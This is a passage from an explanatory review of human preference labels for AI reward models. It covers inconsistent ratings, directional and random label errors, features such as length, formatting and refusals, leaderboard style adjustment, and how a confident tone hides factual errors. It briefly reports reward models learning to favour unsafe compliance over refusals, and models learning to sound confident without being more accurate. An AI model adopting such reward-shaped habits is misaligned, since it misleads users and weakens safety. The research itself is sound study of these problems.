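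Neither dataset consists of choices between two responses. A rating can change without changing which response someone prefers. For example, a participant might rate two responses 80 and 60 in a generous mood, and 65 and 45 in a stricter one. Both ratings drop by 15 points, but the first response still scores higher.

### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate each response by moving an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers acknowledged that such ratings add some noise to each person's answers.

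Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved the same response to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed these to 44 in which the response also came from the same model, and sorted them by the likely cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example, with one annotator's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
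| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the selected cases, not 57% of PRISM. The paper doesn't report how many identical items people rated consistently, so the rate among all identical items can't be calculated.

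The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This largely follows from their method, which treated generic content as a reason for that classification. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that they couldn't observe what the annotators were thinking.

Some of the 44 cases may not be retests. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model at once, and the model could produce the same text twice. In one case, a user thanked the model for its advice, and it replied that it was happy to have helped with investing. One annotator gave this reply both 100 and 50. The model probably produced the reply twice in the same turn, because the same exchange is unlikely to have occurred in two separate conversations.

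Several of the published examples include a rating of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there when they saw a duplicate of a response they had already rated. Ratings could also depend on context, since a plain greeting may seem much better next to three poor ones than next to three lively ones. Whatever the cause, the ratings ranged from 10 to 100, so a developer who had only one of them would have learned almost nothing about the greeting.

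### The reactor prompts

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people how harmful it would be for an AI to give a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts. These are judgements of requests, so they show even less about preferences between responses. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the dataset includes at most two of the 11.

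Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and considered three of them equivalent in meaning:

| Topic of the pair | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% of annotators |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

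The first reactor prompt asks how to override the boron controls and ignore alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator gave the first prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording.

A 100-point difference between these prompts is hard to justify, though the average annotator also rated the first one 15 points higher, perhaps because "maximise power output" sounds like an engineer's goal. If the two are versions of the same starting prompt, the language model also wrote them to differ in harmfulness. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so the data can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary imprecision with a slider.

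The other four pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one, both prompts ask about children tormenting a cat, but the second requests more graphic detail. In 106 of the 392 judgements of these pairs, annotators rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. These judgements still count among the 240 inconsistencies. If they didn't, the PluriHarms rate would fall from 35.7% to about 20%.

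The clearest failures are the 31 judgements (7.9%) that went more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One annotator gave the milder cat prompt 100 and the graphic one 6. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that these ratings reflect a non-attitude, but they can't rule out that the annotator confused the two ends of the scale.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

To compare how consistent annotators were, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within that theme by the variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. They considered annotators with higher ratios less consistent.

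A high ratio can also be a sign of careful judgement. Someone who rates a question about preventing self-harm 5 and a request for methods of self-harm 95 will have a higher ratio than someone who rates both 90.

The ratio also depends on how strict an annotator is, because ratings can't go below 0 or above 100. Suppose three prompts in a mild theme deserve ratings of 0, 20 and 40, and three in a serious theme deserve 60, 80 and 100. A strict annotator adds 40 points to each rating, stopping at 100, and a lenient one subtracts 40, stopping at 0. On the serious theme, the strict annotator gives 100 three times, for a ratio of 0, while the lenient annotator gives 20, 40 and 60, for a ratio of about 0.6. Both annotators' six ratings have the same overall variance, so dividing by it doesn't correct the difference. The effect is reversed on the mild theme, but if most themes are serious, strict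 annotators will look more consistent.

This could explain part of the main result. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

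The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

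PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts (64% come from the middle three of its 11 harm levels), so verdicts flip more easily than they would in ordinary data. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would flip if they removed a random half of the annotators, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and better noise models

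Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency isn't simply due to inattention, because it persists among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear cases sensibly, and because it varies with wording and content. Li and colleagues did exclude eight people who failed an attention check. The rest gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones 7.

This rules out widespread carelessness but not occasional lapses. The PluriHarms task had three attention checks among 150 prompts and took a median of 65 minutes, so a person could pass all three and still misread a prompt. A response that only repeated the user's words received a rating of 47, which Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to someone not reading it.

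Another objection is that developers could solve the problem with better statistics, such as a Bradley-Terry model extended with an error rate for each annotator or a difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that the causes need different remedies. They recommend discarding non-attitudes, improving the question when preferences are constructed, and fixing the task when people misunderstand it. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as they believe the PluriHarms errors do.

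The argument about remedies holds even if the PluriHarms errors aren't skewed in that direction. Estimating a model's additional parameters also requires data, and one label per pair can't show whether the annotator would give the same label again.

Ghafouri and colleagues say in their published abstract that labels often don't reflect genuine preferences. Their data better support an earlier version of the abstract, which said only that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination".

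### Random errors

Suppose that a proportion p of correct labels would favour the better response, and that each label flips with probability e. The better response then wins when a correct label in its favour stays as it is or a label against it flips:

recorded share = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.68. The better response still wins, as it does for any e below 0.5, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives it a smaller lead:

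| Share without errors | Share with e = 0.2 | Score difference without errors | Score difference with e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

Score differences shrink the most when the preference is strong. Even a clearly better response can't win more than 80% of the time, which caps the score difference at 1.39.

Developers can compensate for random errors by collecting more labels. If a random error flips each label with probability e, they need about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels for close pairs, or 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2. Random errors also make training change the model less. At e = 0.2, a response that would have won 80% of the labels wins only 68%. In the ideal case for direct preference optimization with β at 0.1, an 80% share multiplies the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by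 about a million, while a 68% share multiplies it by about 1,900.

Pooled labels can be stable even when individual ones aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected choices between different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements had a label and 0.966 when they didn't, where 1 means perfect agreement between the halves.

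### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose that the better response wins 60% of correct labels and is always the shorter one. If annotators favor longer responses and this flips 40% of its wins, its share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The worse response now wins 64% of the time, and the reward model will give it the higher score.

In this example, 24% of all labels are wrong. If the same proportion had flipped at random, the better response would still have won 55% of the comparisons. When the errors all favor the worse response, the order reverses once the better response loses more than 1 − 0.5 / p of its wins, where p is the share of comparisons it would win without errors. That threshold is 17% for p = 0.6, 38% for p = 0.8 and 47% for p = 0.95, so close pairs are the easiest to reverse.

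Collecting more labels doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, just as it doesn't remove the bias that strained annotators might introduce. Splitting the data into halves won't reveal the bias, because both halves contain it. Repeating items won't reveal it either if annotators prefer the longer response every time. Reordering the responses reveals position bias, but to find length bias, researchers have to change the length while keeping the content the same.

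### Swapping labels on purpose

In a separate experiment from the one with swapped responses, Wu trained reward models on pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. The test pairs kept their original labels. One reward model used DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma, with 2 billion. Wu trained each several times from different random starting points.

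The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. It halved when an estimated 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Under the formula for random errors, the score difference should halve at about 15% for pairs with a share of 0.95 and at 25% for very close pairs. DeBERTa's result falls within this range. Gemma's margin took more swapped labels to halve than the formula predicts, but two models are too few to tell whether size was the reason.

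Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score, barely moved at first:

| Labels swapped | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At 50% corruption, the labels contain no information and accuracy falls to chance. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy won't notice moderate corruption. But accuracy is stable here largely because random errors preserve the order of the responses. Developers can offset a smaller margin, for example by lowering β, but they couldn't correct a reversed order from the scores alone.

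With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently. About 6.1% must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, as two models trained on clean labels from different starting points would also rank some pairs differently.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by their margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs, where people are also most likely to be unsure, do the most damage.

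This result is surprising. When two responses are nearly equal, the label is almost random, so swapping it should do less harm than swapping the label on a clear pair, which teaches the reward model something plainly false. Wu doesn't specify which model supplied the margins used to select the pairs, so how they were chosen may explain the result. Other researchers would need to replicate the finding before developers give close pairs special treatment.

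To test how corrupted scores affect the choice of responses, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best one, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on clean labels. Picking the best of 64 raised the clean model's score by 0.335 when the picking model was also trained on clean labels, but by almost nothing when half of the picking model's training labels were swapped. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of responses increased. This would happen with any scoring method, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first eight, so a rising reward score is not evidence that responses are improving.

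Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly like Wu's, because people probably change their minds more often about slight preferences, and some errors may lean in one direction. The "clean" data also already contained errors. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, swapping 16.3% of all labels at random would bring the total to about 30%. The halving points therefore measure the effect of added errors, and developers can't compare them directly with the 32% of choices that changed in the three-day retest.

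## Which features of responses the labels track

Labelling errors that consistently favour one kind of response can teach a reward model to rank responses wrongly, so developers need to know which kinds their labels favour. Researchers find this out by comparing the chosen and rejected responses in datasets. Labels usually favour direct, well-formatted responses, and often longer ones. In one large sample of votes, severe errors counted against a response and minor ones made no difference. Preferences about jokes and refusals vary so much between datasets that the same feature can help a response in one and hurt it in another.

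### How to recover a preference from labels

Researchers first describe each response by its features, such as its length or whether it contains an error. They then subtract the features of response B from those of response A. Finally, they fit a logistic regression, which predicts the choice from these differences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β₁ · z₁ + β₂ · z₂ + …)))

Each z is the difference in one feature between the two responses, and its coefficient β shows how strongly that difference predicts the choice. The constant α measures any general preference for the first position. Apart from α, this is the Bradley-Terry model with scores calculated from named features.

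In an invented example, annotators judge many pairs of four kinds. Accuracy counts as 1 if only response A is free of errors, and length is measured in hundreds of words:

| Response A compared with B | Accuracy | Length | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, equally long | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Equally accurate, 100 words longer | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| More accurate, 100 words longer | 1 | 1 | 79% |
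| More accurate, 100 words shorter | 1 | −1 | 57% |

The regression gives accuracy a coefficient of 0.8 and every 100 words a coefficient of 0.5. An inaccurate response therefore needs 160 extra words to win as often as an accurate one.

Now suppose that one response in every pair is more accurate, and that it is 100 words longer in 80% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. The longer response wins 71% of the time. A researcher who recorded only length would get a coefficient of 0.91 instead of 0.5, because the length coefficient would include some of the effect of accuracy. Recording accuracy as well fixes this, but only because the more accurate response is sometimes shorter. If it were always 100 words longer, the labels would determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 1.3, so annotators who cared only about length would produce the same data as annotators who cared only about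 accuracy.

### Early studies with prepared lists

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, examined comparisons released by OpenAI in which people chose between AI-written summaries. For 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, they had GPT-4 split each summary into individual facts, check these against the post and judge qualities such as clarity. They set aside the features that both summaries in a pair shared, then counted each remaining feature of the chosen summary as beating each remaining feature of the rejected one. They used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each feature's strength from these wins.

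The feature that most favored a summary was having the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice. Having no invented facts ranked seventh, just ahead of being very long. Having many invented facts ranked last, while a single invented fact made little difference. A summary with no invented facts would beat one with many an estimated 85% of the time, and a very long summary would beat a short one an estimated 71% of the time. The preference for length was clearer in summaries of news articles.

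The tournament can't separate features that occur together. If clear summaries also tend to be long, length will tend to win when clarity does. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that treating features as separate is a strong assumption. They checked the method by adding meaningless random features, none of which ranked near the top or bottom.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used a regression instead. Their data were about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, the company Arena's original website, where users compare answers to their own questions. GPT-4-Turbo annotated the responses for nearly all of 29 properties, such as friendliness, formatting and errors of different severity. The regression used only which response did better on each property, not by how much. The table shows how often a response with fewer errors should win if the two are otherwise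 equal:

| Severity of the errors | Arena users | GPT-4-Turbo as the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

The users' weak reaction to errors is partly due to how it was measured. The researchers agreed with only 85% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had marked, and wrongly marked errors pull the users' figures towards 50%. The comparison also favours GPT-4-Turbo, because a model is likely to react to errors it can detect. Users had to find the errors on their own, often in answers to questions they had asked because they didn't know the answer.

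When users had expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion helped a response more than any other property. Admitting that the model couldn't do something was among the least popular properties in most kinds of conversation, and users especially disliked it in answers to unsafe requests.

### Finding features without a list

Both studies could detect only the features on their lists. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features first and names them afterwards:

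1. **Compare the texts.** An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. The program subtracts the numbers for B from those for A.
2. **Find recurring differences.** A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features while using only about four per pair. This pushes each feature to capture one recurring contrast. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does.
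3. **Name the features.** GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
4. **Predict the labels.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choice while holding the difference in length constant.

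The researchers applied this to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (HH-RLHF), PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models, and pairs of Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

The AUC measures how well the features predict labels. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to one that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. On average across datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with all 1,536 numbers.

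These averages combine very different results across datasets. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on Helpful-Harmless, the source of the mayonnaise and vampire examples. One reason may be that the method ignores the prompt. When the researchers added interactions between prompt and response to a prediction from embeddings, its AUC on Helpful-Harmless rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

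They also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment annotators had written for 5,000 choices. In 60.4% of cases, the reason mentioned at least one of the roughly four features that differed between the two responses, compared with 33.3% for four other features selected at random. This suggests that the features describe differences people can see. It doesn't show that these differences decided the choice, since annotators can be wrong about why they chose a response.

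### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table shows how a feature changes the predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of abstract advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
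| Helpful-Harmless | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Helpful-Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Helpful-Harmless | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

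Each effect is A's win rate when A has more of the feature minus its win rate when B has more. If position doesn't matter, an effect of −31 means the refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time.

Movva and colleagues compared datasets directly by using GPT-5 mini to check 10,000 pairs from each one for the same features. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in Helpful-Harmless. An informal tone was popular on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it lowered the win rate more than any other feature they compared.

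This conflict may come from the topics rather than from differences in people's tastes. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, where a joke is more likely to be out of place than in a Reddit thread. Having both groups judge the same pairs would separate the effect of the people from that of the topics. The conflict matters for training whatever its cause, because developers often combine several preference datasets, and a reward model that can't distinguish the contexts will average the opposing preferences.

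The newer results also qualify the 2024 finding on admitted limits. Expressing uncertainty lowered a response's win rate in Helpful-Harmless, consistent with that finding. But in Chatbot Arena, when one response falsely claimed it could generate images and the other said it couldn't, the claim lowered the win rate by 3 points.

The finding that users favour responses that support their opinions is harder to check. Reddit users favoured responses that were critical and emphasised harms, whereas Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them. This is only indirect evidence about flattery, because a critical response may still agree with the user.

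### Votes against refusals

Refusals have a large and potentially dangerous effect on users' choices in Chatbot Arena. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. They also tended to reject responses that avoided sexual content, even after Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. These results agree with the earlier finding by Li, Zhou and colleagues that people dislike responses that admit limits when the request is unsafe.

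In Helpful-Harmless, by contrast, responses that comply with violent or illegal requests tend to lose. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, since the rejected response in the harmlessness data is the one workers judged more harmful. Chatbot Arena users voted for the answer they liked better, and someone who has asked for something toxic will often prefer the answer that provides it.

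To see how much these votes affect training, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where the feature was strongest. They tested the resulting reward models on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the test.

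The users probably preferred the answers they voted for, so the swapped labels were not necessarily mistakes. The researchers replaced those preferences with a safety standard, as Coyne's extension account allows developers to do. The swaps also changed a ranking of 30 chatbots calculated from the votes. Sixteen moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

AI judges favour refusals somewhat more than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found the largest gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect of fulfilling a sensitive request, rather than refusing it, on a response's chance of being chosen was about four percentage points lower for that model than for people. The other AI judges were closer to people. Replacing human labels with AI labels can therefore change which responses a reward model favours, even when the response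 pairs stay the same.

### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Since August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the group that then published the Chatbot Arena rankings, introduced "style control", they have also offered a version that adjusts for how the answers look:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁ · z₁ + γ₂ · z₂ + …)))

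Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, each z is a difference in style, and each γ is the weight of that difference. The first version adjusted for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

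Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the features analyzed. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, and those for emojis were close to zero.

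Differences between the two regressions may explain why these formatting coefficients are small while Movva and colleagues found a 19-point effect on the same website with length held constant. LMArena's regression has separate terms for headings, lists and bold text, which often appear together, and it also adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer. If a strong chatbot formats nearly all its answers, the regression can attribute much of the benefit of formatting to the chatbot's overall strength. Movva and colleagues used one feature for all three kinds of formatting and didn't adjust for the chatbot, so their estimate may include the effects of other qualities of the chatbots that format heavily.

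Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make in the middle of their own conversations. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Most of the remaining comparisons were presumably ties, since users could also call both responses good or both bad. Adjusting for style changed several positions:

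| Chatbot | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Formatting mattered too. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it from ninth to fifth. Users also tended to prefer responses that had taken longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may subconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but also mentions that a factor missing from the regression could explain the pattern. One possibility is that models that think for longer sometimes give better answers.

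A style adjustment that suits one task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers from search tools and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search again, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. By 2026, Arena was publishing rankings with and without style control for text, image input, search and documents.

In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases in votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Users favoured the response on the left, although PreferRead's annotators had shown no significant preference for either side. Users also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. They may have liked a consistent style, or chosen that company's model because they already liked its answers.

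### Length can stand for useful content

Long responses often contain more information, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias. Hu and colleagues found that short summaries tended to leave out much of the original text. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length then penalises chatbots that write useful explanations, but without the adjustment, chatbots are rewarded for padding their answers. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational, and they planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

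A trial could add relevant information to one copy of a response and empty phrases of the same length to another. If both versions won equally often, users would be responding to length itself. If only the informative version won more often than the original, the apparent preference for length would be a preference for content. Researchers can test other features the same way, for example by changing the tone while keeping the errors fixed.

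### Features that predict a choice without causing it

A feature can predict annotators' labels even if they didn't notice it. In Community Alignment, the labels strongly disfavour responses that promote sustainability. The examples suggest that annotators may have rejected these responses for not answering the question, rather than out of hostility to environmental concerns, and 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The chosen response recommended a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand.

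The correlation can still do harm because, as Movva and colleagues note, a reward model can learn from a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices. A model trained on such pairs might give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

An average effect can also hide a minority with the opposite preference. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

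### Features that rarely differ

Labels can reveal a preference for a feature only if the two responses differ in that feature. If both responses in every pair express secular values, the labels can't show whether annotators would have preferred traditional ones. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but their labels measure different preferences. PRISM's responses come from many different models and differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", so its responses differ more in what they recommend.

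Rare differences are also hard to measure. If a feature differs in 13% of 10,000 pairs, researchers can estimate its win rate to within about 3 percentage points. If it differs in only 1%, the margin is about 10 points, so they could miss a moderate preference. Because the sparse autoencoder doesn't use the labels, developers can run it before paying annotators and replace pairs that lack the differences they want to study.

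Accuracy is the most important feature missing from the newer results. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Li, Zhou and colleagues' finding of a weak reaction to errors. Even in a regression that included accuracy, a small coefficient wouldn't show whether annotators missed errors or noticed and forgave them, because the label would be the same either way.

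## Whether labels reflect the property being judged

Researchers can test whether annotators judged the property the developer asked them to judge by changing either that property or only surface features of the response, then checking how the labels change. When asked to judge factual accuracy, annotators miss many errors, and they miss more when the answer sounds confident.

### Two tests of validity

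The first test is sensitivity: the label should change when the judged property changes and everything else stays the same. The second is invariance: the label should stay the same when only a surface feature changes. Four versions of one answer are enough for both tests:

| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sunlight definitely takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. | Sunlight possibly takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. |
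| False | Sunlight definitely takes about three minutes to reach the Earth. | Sunlight possibly takes about three minutes to reach the Earth. |

If labelers are judging accuracy, they should prefer the true version of a response to a false version in the same tone. Between two equally true versions, they should choose the more confident one about half the time.

Labels can pass the first test and still mislead. Suppose that being true adds 1 to a version's Bradley-Terry score and sounding confident adds 1.5. The true version beats the false one 73% of the time when both have the same tone, but a confident false version beats a hesitant true one 62% of the time. Researchers therefore need to run both tests on the same material. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a design that randomly assigns a tone to explanations with and without reasoning errors. It sets the tone by swapping words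 like "perhaps" for words like "definitely", and checks that the edits don't change the length.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early version of these tests on the language models of the time. They first examined which errors affect people's overall opinion of a response. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

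Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt had much less effect. The other four kinds occurred in less than 1% of texts, too rarely to show how much people mind them. Factual errors may have had a weak effect because people care little about them, or because the crowdworkers who marked errors missed so many that their marks were a poor guide to accuracy.

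A second experiment supports the latter. Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt that told the model to sound uncertain, authoritative, simple or complex. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of responses with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Requested style | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
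|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about half as many errors as the researchers did in hesitant responses, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Complex language did not significantly change the number they reported.

The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match 6 errors in 48 hesitant responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The instructions changed more than the tone, because hesitant responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment is therefore an imperfect test of invariance, but a large gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers remains in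 every style except the hesitant one.

Lack of time could explain much of the gap. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up, but they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on two responses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a professional annotator needed about three minutes to check a single claim, with the relevant web pages already collected. The responses in that study contained 11 claims on average. The crowdworkers can't have looked up more than a few claims, so they must have judged the rest by how plausible they sounded.

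More assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues regard this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Newer experiments on tone and citations

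A hesitant tone can help people judge whether a model's message is correct if it appears mainly when the model is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged messages about moves in a puzzle. When the researchers added hedges to the messages about wrong moves, people became better at telling right from wrong. In another version, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which matched its mistakes poorly. People then accepted 60% of the correct moves, compared with 79% without hedges, without a similar improvement in spotting the wrong ones.

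Annotators who trust a confident tone may be using a reasonable shortcut that fails with a particular model. Their labels still favor a confident tone, so a model trained on them can learn to sound confident without being right more often.

Users can also favour an answer because of citations that don't support its claims. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes on answers from AI search tools and found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances almost as much (a coefficient of 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

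The result doesn't hold everywhere. In *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. People who vote on scientific answers may also know the literature better than other voters, but these studies didn't have both groups judge the same answers, so they can't show whether the difference comes from the voters or the questions.

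### When one impression affects every score

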